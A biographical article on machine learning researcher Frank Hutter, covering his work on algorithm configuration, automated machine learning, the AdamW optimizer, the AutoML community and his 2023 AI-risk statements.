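# The career of Frank Hutter, machine learning researcher and co-founder of Prior Labs

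## Algorithm configuration and the doctorate at British Columbia

Frank Hutter is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, mainly on automating the tuning that experts otherwise do by hand. He received a Diplom, roughly a master's degree, from Darmstadt University of Technology in 2004 and then moved to Vancouver for a doctorate at the University of British Columbia (UBC), which he completed in October 2009. His old UBC home page lists Holger Hoos as his main supervisor and Kevin Leyton-Brown and Kevin Murphy as co-supervisors. He stayed at UBC as a postdoctoral researcher until 2013, when he moved to the University of Freiburg on a grant from Germany's Emmy Noether Programme. He is now a professor there and a co-founder of Prior Labs, which builds models that make predictions from tables of data. He is not Marcus Hutter, the Google DeepMind researcher known for the theory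 of universal artificial intelligence.

### What there is to tune

Most of the UBC work concerns hard computational problems. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether the variables in a formula, joined by "and", "or" and "not", can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 300 variables there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, so a solver cannot try them all. SAT is also NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no method can be fast on every formula. Many formulas that matter in practice are much easier. In *Doing a PhD in AI*, a talk from his postdoctoral years, Hutter pointed out that when formulas come from hardware and software checking, solvers can handle hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds.

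Solvers manage this with heuristics, which have parameters. A parameter here is anything about the algorithm that the user can change, such as a numerical threshold or the choice between two rules for picking the next variable. CPLEX is a commercial solver for mixed integer programming, the task of optimising a quantity under constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. According to Hoos in *Automated Algorithm Configuration*, its running time can vary by a factor of more than 50 depending on the settings of 76 parameters. In machine learning, "parameter" usually means a number that the model learns from data, so researchers there use "hyperparameter" for a setting that someone has to choose before training, though the tuning task is much the same in both fields.

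Hutter gave his doctoral thesis, *Automated Configuration of Algorithms for Solving Hard Computational Problems* (2009), to the automatic version of this task, algorithm configuration. It won him the Canadian AI association's 2010 award for the best AI thesis completed at a Canadian university in the previous year. The formal problem starts from an algorithm, a set Θ of allowed settings and a distribution D of problem instances, where an instance is one concrete problem such as a single formula. There is also a cutoff time, after which a run ends whether or not it has succeeded, and a function o that measures the cost of a run. The goal is the setting with the lowest expected cost:

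$$c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\,[\,o(\theta, \pi)\,], \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} c(\theta)$$

The thesis definition also allows other statistics, such as the median. In most of the experiments, Hutter measured performance by running time and counted an unfinished run as ten times the cutoff time.

Nobody can write c(θ) down as a formula. The only way to measure it is to run the algorithm and time it, which means deciding which settings to try, how many instances to try them on, and how long to let each run continue. The last decision hardly arises in textbook optimization, where every evaluation takes the same time. Here a bad setting can take thousands of times longer to evaluate than a good one.

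Configuration produces one setting for the whole distribution. Hutter also worked at UBC on algorithm selection, which picks a solver for each new instance.

### ParamILS

Hutter's first configuration tool, ParamILS, began as a side project during his Diplom and grew out of scripts he had written to automate his experiments. He credits a 2005 summer internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge with helping him settle on parameter optimization as a dissertation topic. The fullest account of the tool is *ParamILS* (2014), a repost of a 2009 journal article by Hutter, Hoos and colleagues.

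The method starts from what people do by hand, which is to change one parameter at a time and keep whatever helps. The trouble with doing only that is that it stops at the first setting that no single change improves. ParamILS (the last three letters stand for "iterated local search") goes on from there:

1. Compare the default setting with ten random ones and start from the best.
2. Change one parameter at a time, in random order. Move as soon as a change helps, and repeat until no single change does.
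3. Make three random changes in a row to get away from that spot, then repeat step 2.
4. Keep the new result if it is at least as good as the old one, and otherwise go back. Return to step 3 until time runs out, with a 1% chance each round of jumping to a random setting.

BasicILS and FocusedILS differ in how many instances they use to test each setting. BasicILS, the simpler version, tests every setting on the same fixed number. With just one instance it was fast but unreliable, and in one experiment it picked a setting that did worse than the default on new instances. FocusedILS begins with a few runs per setting and gives more runs to the settings that keep winning, always comparing two settings on the same instances. Hutter and his co-authors proved that the probability of FocusedILS finding the best setting approaches one as the search time grows without limit, provided the number of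 settings is finite and the cost estimates converge. The proof gives little indication of how well a five-hour search will do.

Leyton-Brown contributed adaptive capping, the idea of stopping poor runs early. Once a setting has used more time than its rival needed for the whole set of instances, it can no longer win, so its run is stopped. A more aggressive variant drops any setting as soon as its mean time is certain to exceed twice that of the best one so far.

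This invented example leaves out the random starts. A solver has two parameters, a restart interval (short, medium or long) and a branching rule (A or B), and there are three training formulas. The default, long with A, takes 4, 6 and 20 seconds, a mean of 10. ParamILS tries medium with A, which takes 3, 5 and 7 seconds, a mean of 5, and adopts it. Any other configuration now has to finish all three formulas within 15 seconds. Short with A has not finished the first formula by then, so ParamILS stops it. Medium with B takes 4 and 6 seconds on the first two formulas and runs out of time 5 seconds into the third. No single change now helps, and a person would probably give up here. Short with B would take only 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but reaching it from medium with A means changing both parameters. ParamILS next makes three random changes, which might lead to long with B, and from there it only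 has to change the restart interval.

### What the tuning achieved

The main experiments used three solvers. SAPS, which Hutter helped write in 2002, is a SAT solver with four parameters. SPEAR, by Domagoj Babić, is a SAT solver with 26. For CPLEX, Hutter and his colleagues spent one person-day with the manual deciding which parameters to include, and the 63 they kept allowed about 10³⁷ possible configurations. They split each set of problems in half, tuned on one half and tested on the other. The table gives mean solver running times on the test half, in seconds, using the configuration from the FocusedILS run that did best in training. An unfinished solver run counts as ten times the cutoff, which was 5 seconds in the first five rows and 300 seconds in the rest.

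| Solver | Problems | Default | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAPS | Graph colouring | 20.41 | 0.26 |
| SAPS | Quasigroup completion | 12.97 | 4.29 |
| SPEAR | Graph colouring | 9.74 | 6.6 |
| SPEAR | Quasigroup completion | 2.65 | 1.21 |
| CPLEX | Combinatorial auctions, small | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| CPLEX | Combinatorial auctions, large | 72 | 10.5 |
| CPLEX | Machine-job assignment | 5.37 | 2.35 |
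| CPLEX | Lot sizing | 712 | 23.4 |
| CPLEX | Mixed-integer knapsack | 64.8 | 1.19 |
| CPLEX | Quadratic programs from RNA research | 969 | 525 |

When runs could last up to an hour, the gain for SAPS on graph colouring was a factor of 3,540. I would not read too much into that number, because in a control experiment in the same paper, randomly sampling SAPS settings, with no local search, cut the training time on those problems from 19.93 seconds to 0.46, against 0.38 for BasicILS. The old default was a bad fit for graph colouring, and almost any search would have revealed that. On the small auction problems for CPLEX, which has an enormous space of settings, random sampling only cut the time from 1.61 seconds to 1.45, while BasicILS reached 0.72. The CPLEX results are also more impressive because the vendor had put a lot of work into the defaults.

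The most practical case was SPEAR, which Babić had built for checking software. He had generated the test problems himself and spent a week tuning it by hand, but with its default settings SPEAR still failed to solve some of the software problems in a day of computing. After ParamILS tuned it on problems of that kind, SPEAR solved every one in the test set within 20 seconds, an average speed-up of more than 500 times. On hardware verification problems, the speed-up was 4.5 times. Hutter also reports a gain of more than 360 times for GLS+, an algorithm for finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network, which had been the subject of his Diplom thesis.

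### Predicting running times: SATzilla and SMAC

ParamILS can evaluate a setting only by running it. Much of Hutter's other work at UBC was on predicting running times, beginning with algorithm selection. No single SAT solver is best on every formula, so Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) built SATzilla, which uses the features of a new formula to predict how well each of several solvers will do on it, and then picks one. They improved on their version from a year earlier by making the construction fully automatic and adding solvers based on local search.

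SATzilla earned its four authors the 2010 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, almost certainly for the 2008 journal article. UBC Computer Science's *IJCAII-JAIR Best Paper Award* (2010) instead gives the title of a 2007 conference paper, "SATzilla-07". But JAIR, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, reserves the prize for articles it published in the preceding five years, and the 2007 paper did not appear there.

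In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) then studied prediction as a subject in its own right. They built models that predict an algorithm's running time from the features of a problem instance, and tested them on satisfiability, mixed integer programming and the travelling salesperson problem. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2014. According to the journal's list of winners, the paper shared the 2021 Prominent Paper Award with one on crowdsourcing.

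The same kind of prediction can guide configuration. A surrogate model is a statistical model that quickly predicts how well an untried setting will perform. Bayesian optimization uses such a model's predictions, and their uncertainty, to choose what to try next. Earlier methods of this kind could handle only numerical parameters and a single problem instance. Hutter worked on removing both limits in the second half of his thesis. *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, presented SMAC, a tool built on that work, in 2011.

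SMAC's surrogate is a random forest, here a set of ten decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the runs so far. Every tree takes a setting and the features of an instance and predicts the logarithm of the running time. The average over the trees, μ, is the prediction, and their spread, σ, measures the uncertainty. Trees cope well with parameters that are choices between rules, which most earlier surrogates could not use at all. SMAC then scores candidate settings by expected improvement, the amount by which a setting should beat the best mean time so far, f_min, if a failure to beat it counts as zero:

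$$EI(\theta) = f_{\min}\,\Phi(v) - e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}\,\Phi(v - \sigma), \qquad v = \frac{\ln f_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is high when the predicted time is low or the uncertainty is large. In the invented example, suppose the best setting so far is medium with A, at 5 seconds. The forest predicts 4.8 seconds for long with B, and the trees' predictions are close together (σ = 0.05). For short with B it predicts 6 seconds, and the trees' predictions vary widely (σ = 0.8). The formula gives an expected improvement of 0.22 seconds for long with B and 0.79 for short with B, so SMAC would try short with B first, even though its predicted time is worse than the best so far.

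SMAC uses local search on the model to find settings with high scores, which takes little compute because it needs no solver runs, and adds random settings so that the model keeps getting unbiased data. It then compares each candidate with the best setting so far on one instance, then two more, then four more, and rejects the candidate as soon as it performs worse. Finally, it adds the new runs to the forest's training data and repeats the cycle.

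Hutter and his co-authors compared SMAC with FocusedILS, a genetic algorithm called GGA, and ROAR, which runs the same races as SMAC but picks its candidates at random. They used 17 tuning tasks with a cutoff of 5 seconds per run. SMAC was best or statistically tied for best on all six tasks with many instances. On knapsack problems, CPLEX took 4.87 seconds with its default settings, 2.81 with the settings ROAR found, 2.71 with those from FocusedILS and 1.20 with those from SMAC. Many of the other differences were a few percent. ROAR did surprisingly well on the solvers with few parameters, so much of SMAC's strength there must come from the racing and not from the model. The model helped on CPLEX, which had the largest search space.

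### Computing cost and transfer

Tuning of this kind saves human time but can take a lot of machine time. For the thesis, Hutter ran 1,000 random settings on every training instance for two tasks to see how performance varied across settings, which took 1.5 and 2.5 months of processor time. The larger CPLEX experiments took two processor days per search, with ten searches per method for each problem set. Hutter and colleagues noted that a single five-hour search is usually enough when the solver needs only seconds per instance, and that separate searches can run in parallel. Early stopping also saves time, but the first version of SMAC lacked it. In one trial with a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, SMAC made only 49 solver runs in two processor days, and it did three times worse than ParamILS on that problem set. Hutter and colleagues wrote that they were working on adding early stopping.

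Stopping runs too early can make a search fail. One of the ten FocusedILS searches on the knapsack problems cut runs off so early that none succeeded, and it returned a setting that solved nothing in the test set. The usual remedy was to run several searches and keep the one with the best training result, which would have caught this failure.

A more basic worry is that the tuned settings only work on problems like those in the training set. The ParamILS paper did not claim a better default for CPLEX, only better settings for one fairly uniform set of problems at a time. It recommended tuning on uniform sets and holding back separate test problems. Even with these precautions, the gains could depend on the time limit. On the RNA problems, the tuned CPLEX did well on new instances within the 300-second cutoff used in training, but the advantage did not carry over when runs could last an hour.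 For a user with a real mixture of problems, algorithm selection, as in SATzilla, looks like the better answer, since a single setting has to compromise.

Some people also doubted that this work mattered outside NP-hard problems. Hoos and Hutter replied in a conference tutorial, *Programming by Optimization*, with examples of similar automatic tuning in linear algebra, sorting, compilers and database servers. Hutter's thesis had listed machine learning as a promising application, and SMAC's best-known use was in a machine learning system called Auto-WEKA.

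## Automated machine learning at Freiburg

Hutter moved to Freiburg on an Emmy Noether grant from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded his own junior research group. He planned to continue the UBC work there. The DFG's project record, *Advanced Methods for Automated Optimization and Modeling of the Empirical Performance*, lists applications from software verification to public transport, but not machine learning. The project ran until 2021.

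The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2024), a research institute he later joined, says he became a full professor in 2016, while other accounts say 2017. The University of Freiburg's *ERC Starting Grant for Dr. Frank Hutter*, a notice about a grant he won in 2016, still calls him "Dr." rather than "Prof.", so he probably took up the chair in late 2016 or early 2017.

### Choosing an algorithm and its settings together

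Before he left Vancouver, Hutter had already begun to apply algorithm configuration to machine learning. Anyone who wants to learn from a dataset has to pick a learning algorithm, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and then set its hyperparameters. Earlier research had mostly treated these as two separate problems, although the best algorithm for a dataset often depends on how well someone has tuned each candidate. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, combined them into one, which they called combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH:

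$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of available algorithms, Λ⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of allowed settings for algorithm j, and ℒ is the error, which in their experiments is the share of wrong classifications. The program calculates the average error by cross-validation. It splits the training data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The solution is the pair of algorithm and settings with the lowest average error.

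Thornton and his co-authors combined the formula's two nested searches into one by treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter. This choice sits at the top of a tree, and the settings below it matter only if the search has picked the algorithm they belong to. SMAC, the configuration tool from 2011, can search such a tree. It can also compare candidates on one part of the training data at a time, as it did with problem instances, and drop a poor candidate after a single part.

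CASH is the core of automated machine learning (AutoML), which chooses and tunes a machine learning system for a dataset with little or no expert work. Neural architecture search is a branch of AutoML that searches for the structure of a neural network, such as the number and type of its layers and the connections between them. Meta-learning uses experience from earlier datasets or tasks to do better or faster on a new one. Auto-WEKA solved CASH without meta-learning, starting from scratch on every dataset.

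### Auto-WEKA

Auto-WEKA searches all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, an open-source machine learning package, along with methods for discarding unhelpful columns of the data. Twelve of the algorithms wrap or combine others, which makes the search space very large. The space has 786 hyperparameters and would contain more than 10⁴⁷ configurations even if each hyperparameter were limited to ten values.

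The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. On Dorothea, a drug-discovery dataset, the best algorithm with default settings got 4.93% of the test cases wrong and the worst 99.24%. For a fairer baseline, Thornton and colleagues used cross-validation to pick the best of the 39 algorithms with default settings. A stronger baseline also tried random settings from a grid, which took an average of 400 processor hours per dataset. Auto-WEKA ran four 30-hour searches in parallel and kept the result with the lowest cross-validation error. The table gives the percentage of wrong test predictions for seven of the 21 datasets, with SMAC as the search method.

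| Dataset | Training rows | Best default | Random grid | Auto-WEKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small version | 10,000 | 65.91 | 64.54 | 55.93 |
| Rotated digits on background images | 12,000 | 63.14 | 58.16 | 55.84 |
| Convex shapes | 8,000 | 25.96 | 26.76 | 22.05 |
| Wine quality | 3,425 | 37.51 | 36.08 | 33.70 |
| Semeion handwritten digits | 1,115 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 5.03 |
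| German credit | 700 | 27.33 | 27.33 | 28.33 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,050 | 28.44 | 28.44 | 37.56 |

Thornton and colleagues counted 15 wins over both baselines, three ties and three losses. That count is a little generous. They ran Auto-WEKA with two Bayesian optimization methods, SMAC and TPE, and counted whichever did better on each dataset's test data, which a user would not know in advance. By their figures, Auto-WEKA with SMAC alone had 12 wins, three ties and six losses.

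Most of the losses were on small datasets, where a search through so many models can find one that does well in cross-validation by luck. On Secom, which has about 1,100 training rows, settings with lower error during SMAC's search tended to have higher error on held-out data (the rank correlation was −0.56). On the 11 largest datasets, one of the two versions always came first.

The KDD data mining conference published the paper in 2013 and gave it its Test of Time Award for research in 2023.

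### Auto-sklearn

Auto-WEKA wastes information by ignoring earlier datasets and discarding every model it trains except the best one. Auto-sklearn, which the Freiburg group built on the Python library scikit-learn, addresses both problems. Feurer, Klein and colleagues described it in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (2015).

The first addition uses meta-learning to choose where the search starts. The group took 140 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and ran SMAC on each for 24 hours to find a good configuration. They also described every dataset by 38 numbers, such as its row count, its number of classes and the skewness of its columns. For a new dataset, Auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers, finds the 25 most similar datasets and tries their stored configurations first. SMAC then fine-tunes from those results using Bayesian optimization, which would be slow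 to reach that stage from scratch in such a large space.

The second addition is an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Auto-sklearn keeps the 50 best models from the search and fills the ensemble's 50 places one at a time, always adding the model that most improves the combined predictions on held-out data. The same model can be added more than once, and one that fills ten places gets a fifth of the weight. Building the ensemble takes little extra computation because the search has already trained the models. Using an ensemble also let the researchers leave out WEKA-style combinations of algorithms, which reduced the search space to 110 hyperparameters.

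On the 21 Auto-WEKA datasets, a version of Auto-sklearn without either addition was significantly better than Auto-WEKA on six, tied on 12 and worse on three. It cut the error on Amazon reviews from 30% to 16%, and on the rotated digits from 60.34% to 46.92%. These gains must come from scikit-learn's algorithms and the smaller search space. On the three datasets where it did worse, more than half of Auto-WEKA's runs had chosen pruned decision trees, which scikit-learn did not offer. To test the additions, Feurer and colleagues compared versions with and without them on 140 datasets, for about an hour each, and found that both helped. They reported average ranks, which show how often a version did better but not by how much.

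Both systems can only recombine what their libraries contain. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020) pointed out that neither can construct a new classification algorithm.

Auto-sklearn also did well in competition. ChaLearn, which organises machine learning contests, ran an AutoML challenge in which programs had to make predictions on new datasets within a fixed computing budget and without human help. Hutter's team won the first edition in 2015–16 and the second in 2017–18, according to the University of Freiburg (2019).

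### AdamW

By his own account, Hutter's most cited paper is *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which is about training neural networks rather than choosing them. It corrected a flaw in how people used Adam, a popular training method.

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, using the gradient to set the direction for each weight. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that weights with large gradients do not move too far. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which can help the network do better on new data. The usual way to get it was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the error and so adds λθ to the gradient. This is the same as weight decay in plain gradient descent, once the coefficient is rescaled by the learning rate, but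 not in Adam, which also divides the λθ term by the typical size of recent gradients.

AdamW computes the gradient g from the error alone and keeps running averages of it and of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then takes the step and applies the decay separately:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

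The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, α is the learning rate, ε prevents division by zero, and η_t is a multiplier that can change during training.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their gradients are typically about 10 and 0.1. In Adam with L2 regularization, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the penalty reduces the first weight by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.0001. The first gets a hundredth of the regularization only because its gradients are larger. AdamW shrinks both weights by the same fraction.

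Separating the two terms also makes tuning easier. With L2 regularization, the best penalty depends on the learning rate, so changing only one can make the results worse even when changing both would help. Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the two and found that AdamW made the choices largely independent. They also found that L2 regularization barely improved Adam's results, the best of which were about the same with no penalty at all. In longer runs, AdamW's test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. That closed most of the gap to plain gradient descent with momentum, which had been the better choice for images.

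These were image tasks, and Loshchilov and Hutter wrote that others should check the result more widely. AdamW has since become a standard way to train large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ, but its formula multiplies the decay by the learning rate, unlike the 2017 rule. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a λ of 0.1 shrinks each weight by only 0.003% per step. Doubling the learning rate doubles the decay, so this form brings back some of the dependence between the two settings that Loshchilov and Hutter had removed.

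### Three European grants

The AdamW work was part of the project funded by the first of Hutter's three grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. The 2016 Starting Grant gave him nearly 1.5 million euros over five years to make deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, usable by non-experts. Tuning methods usually treat a training run as a black box and use only its final result. Hutter wanted to find good settings "about 100 times faster" by using results from similar datasets and short runs on part of the data.

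*Data-Driven Methods for Modelling and Optimizing the Empirical Performance*, the project's final report in CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the period to the end of 2021 and lists five main achievements. One is the first book on AutoML, which Hutter edited with Lars Kotthoff and Joaquin Vanschoren and which, according to the report, helped establish the field. Another is AdamW. A third is evidence that simple neural networks, if tuned automatically over a broad range of settings, can beat older methods on tabular data (data in rows and columns).

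The fourth is BOHB, a tuning method that combines Bayesian optimization with Hyperband. Hyperband tries many settings briefly and spends more computing time only on the best. BOHB uses a surrogate model to choose which settings to try. The report gives a speed-up of more than 50 times over traditional black-box methods for BOHB, and of up to 100 times for separate work on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. So by Hutter's own figures, he reached his target in at least one case.

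The last achievement is a set of benchmarks for neural architecture search. They store the results of already trained networks, so researchers can test a search method by looking up results. Hutter added architecture search to his original plan because the proposal's reviewers asked for it. He also received $75,800 from Google for work on searching architectures and hyperparameters together.

In 2020, Hutter received his second ERC grant, a Proof of Concept Grant for AutoML. Proof of Concept Grants are meant to help grant holders bring their research into use. The ERC capped them at 150,000 euros at the time.

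The Consolidator Grant is worth 2 million euros and runs from 1 May 2022 to 30 April 2027. Its project, Deep Learning 2.0, applies meta-learning to parts of deep learning that people still design by hand. According to the University of Freiburg's *Active Funded Projects*, the methods should also take account of goals besides accuracy, such as fairness, training cost and energy use. Bosch also agreed in 2019 to provide 6.4 million euros for Hutter's basic research until the end of 2022, more than the three ERC grants combined.

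### Language-model agents as tuners

Language models now offer another way to automate this work. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program has a model edit the training code of a small language model, run it, look at the result and try again. If that works better than a search algorithm, much of classical AutoML could become unnecessary. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. Hutter co-authored the paper, and Consolidator Grant money partly funded it.

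Each trial trained a language model with about 50 million parameters for five minutes. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, and the group repeated every experiment three times. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991. Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters. The group extracted these automatically from Karpathy's code but set the allowed ranges by hand. Some agents could rewrite the code freely. Qwen 27B is an open-weight model, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two strongest models in the test.

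| Method | Can change | Mean best score (± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
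| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | All the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

With the same 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat the Qwen agent, which did worse than random search. Memory failures cannot fully explain the results, although Ferreira and colleagues emphasize avoiding them. SMAC did well despite failing in 36% of its trials, and the worst agent almost never failed. That agent made only tiny changes between trials and barely improved on the starting configuration.

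The result for code editing is much closer. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that even Opus 4.6 fell short of the best classical method, but its average was only 0.0002 behind TPE's. Each had three runs, and the spread was about ten times that gap, so I'd call it a tie. Opus 4.6 also had a better average than SMAC and CMA-ES, and stronger models have come out since.

Centaur is the group's combination of the two approaches. It builds on CMA-ES, a classical method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards settings that worked. In 30% of trials, Centaur gives a language model the current distribution, the next candidate and recent results. The model can replace the candidate, and nearly always does. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a form of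 attention that needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run.

In the same run, though, the language model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so it was not a better searcher overall. When Qwen 27B chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. The claim that a model with 0.8 billion parameters is enough to beat every classical method rests on a lead of 0.0002 over TPE. The lead with Opus 4.6 is larger, but it also comes from one task with three runs per method.

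For AutoML, the tests support keeping a search algorithm when people have already decided which settings to vary. They provide less evidence about who should make that decision. An agent that edits code can change things that nobody listed as a hyperparameter, which Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn could not do. Ferreira and colleagues also did not give the language models any tools. With tools, an agent could write the training code and then run TPE or SMAC to tune it.

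## The AutoML community, ELLIS and positions on AI risk

Researchers in automated machine learning (AutoML) had no regular meeting of their own until 2014. That year Hutter and six colleagues organised the first AutoML workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field. The workshop's *Call for Contributions* lists the other organisers as Rich Caruana, Rémi Bardenet, Misha Bilenko, Isabelle Guyon, Balázs Kégl and Hugo Larochelle. The invited speakers included Holger Hoos, Hutter's doctoral supervisor, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who ten years later was first author of a paper on AI risk that Hutter co-wrote.

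### From workshop to conference

The AutoML workshop ran every year until 2021, and Hutter helped organise all eight editions, according to *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, a profile on the German AI learning platform KI-Campus. Roman Garnett and Joaquin Vanschoren chaired the 2017 workshop, with Hutter on the committee. Katharina Eggensperger and Matthias Feurer, who both earned their doctorates in his group, were among the organisers in 2019, when the workshop had more than a hundred participants.

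The website automl.org began as the workshop's home page and grew to include software documentation, benchmark descriptions and plain-language accounts of new papers. Hutter, Eggensperger, Feurer and Marius Lindauer closed it in August 2026 because their groups had spread across several universities and Lindauer's had expanded well beyond AutoML. In their farewell post, *Thank You, and Farewell*, Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the two ChaLearn contests had done the most to prove their case. Auto-sklearn won six of the ten phases of the first contest. In the second, a version by Feurer, Eggensperger, Stefan Falkner, Lindauer and Hutter beat all 41 other systems. The winners are not neutral judges of what the contests proved, but the organisers chose the datasets, which makes the contests a harder test than a benchmark that researchers pick for their own method.

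Hutter, Lars Kotthoff and Vanschoren made their 2019 book, *Automated Machine Learning: Methods, Systems, Challenges*, free to read from publication. In 2020 the Freiburg group and its partners launched the first open online course on AutoML, which Hutter co-teaches. A yearly AutoML school has run since 2021, first online and then in Freiburg, Munich, Hannover, Tübingen and Dortmund.

By then, besides the workshop, several large conferences had their own sessions on AutoML or on parts of it, such as neural architecture search, and people working on similar problems often did not meet. *Announcing the Automated Machine Learning Conference 2022* gave this as the main reason for a separate conference. Another reason was that authors would be more likely to get reviewers who knew the subject. Hutter co-initiated the conference and was its first general chair, while Guyon, Lindauer and Mihaela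 van der Schaar chaired the programme. It took place in Baltimore in July 2022, with 170 attendees.

*AutoML-Conf 2022* (Hutter, 2021), the call for papers that Hutter sent to a machine learning mailing list, required anyone submitting an experimental paper to share their code and discuss the work's limitations and broader impact. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, but only the organisers could reject it on those grounds. The keynote speakers included Timnit Gebru, known for research on the harms of badly designed or misapplied AI, and Jeff Clune, who has proposed algorithms that generate AI and who later co-wrote a paper on AI risk with Hutter.

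The code rule seems to have improved reproducibility, though the evidence is thin. In an exit survey, 77.7% of those who answered rated the papers as more reproducible than those at ICML, but only 35 people took part, and only 11 of them had attended ICML that year. *Wrapping Up AutoML-Conf 2022 and Introducing the 2023 Edition* includes a caution about the small sample.

Hutter chaired the conference again in 2023, in Potsdam, after announcing that he would then step down. To prevent conflicts of interest, neither he nor the programme chairs could submit papers to the main track in those two years. Garnett was general chair in 2025 and Tome Eftimov in 2026, when the fifth conference met in Ljubljana.

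Many of the people who built the AutoML community passed through Hutter's laboratory. Lindauer came to Freiburg in 2014 and left for a professorship in Hannover in 2019. Eggensperger and Feurer are now professors at TU Dortmund. Steven Adriaensen, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, currently stands in for Hutter as substitute professor in Freiburg. In 2023 the university gave Hutter its award for excellent supervision of doctoral students.

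### ELLIS and EurAI

Hutter's other institutional roles are mostly in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. This network connects machine learning researchers across Europe through joint research programmes, a doctoral programme and local units, which are groups of researchers at existing institutions. Freiburg was one of the 17 founding units. ELLIS elected Hutter a fellow in 2019, and he became director of the Freiburg unit in 2021, according to the University of Freiburg. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) elected him a fellow in 2021.

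The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a research organisation with its own staff, opened in July 2023 with an endowment of 100 million euros from the Hector Foundation and 25 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Hutter joined as a Hector Endowed Fellow and principal investigator while keeping his Freiburg chair, and by May 2024 he was listing the institute as an affiliation on his papers. The institute reported that Bernhard Schölkopf, its scientific director, welcomed him as someone who builds tools that let non-experts use the latest machine learning.

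### Public statements in 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 3 April, Hutter gave a statement to the Science Media Center Germany, which collects comments from scientists for journalists. The center's entry, *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, lists the statement under the title "Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung" (risks of current AI research), with the topics ethics, artificial intelligence, language models and general artificial intelligence. Jessica Heesen of the University of Tübingen gave a statement under the same title. The timing suggests that Hutter was responding to the letter, but the entry gives only a title and topics and does not show whether he supported a pause.

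His position was clearer eight weeks later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived the next day lists Hutter among the AI scientists, as professor of machine learning and head of the ELLIS unit in Freiburg. The current web page shows a shorter selection of names, which omits Hutter and many other early signatories.

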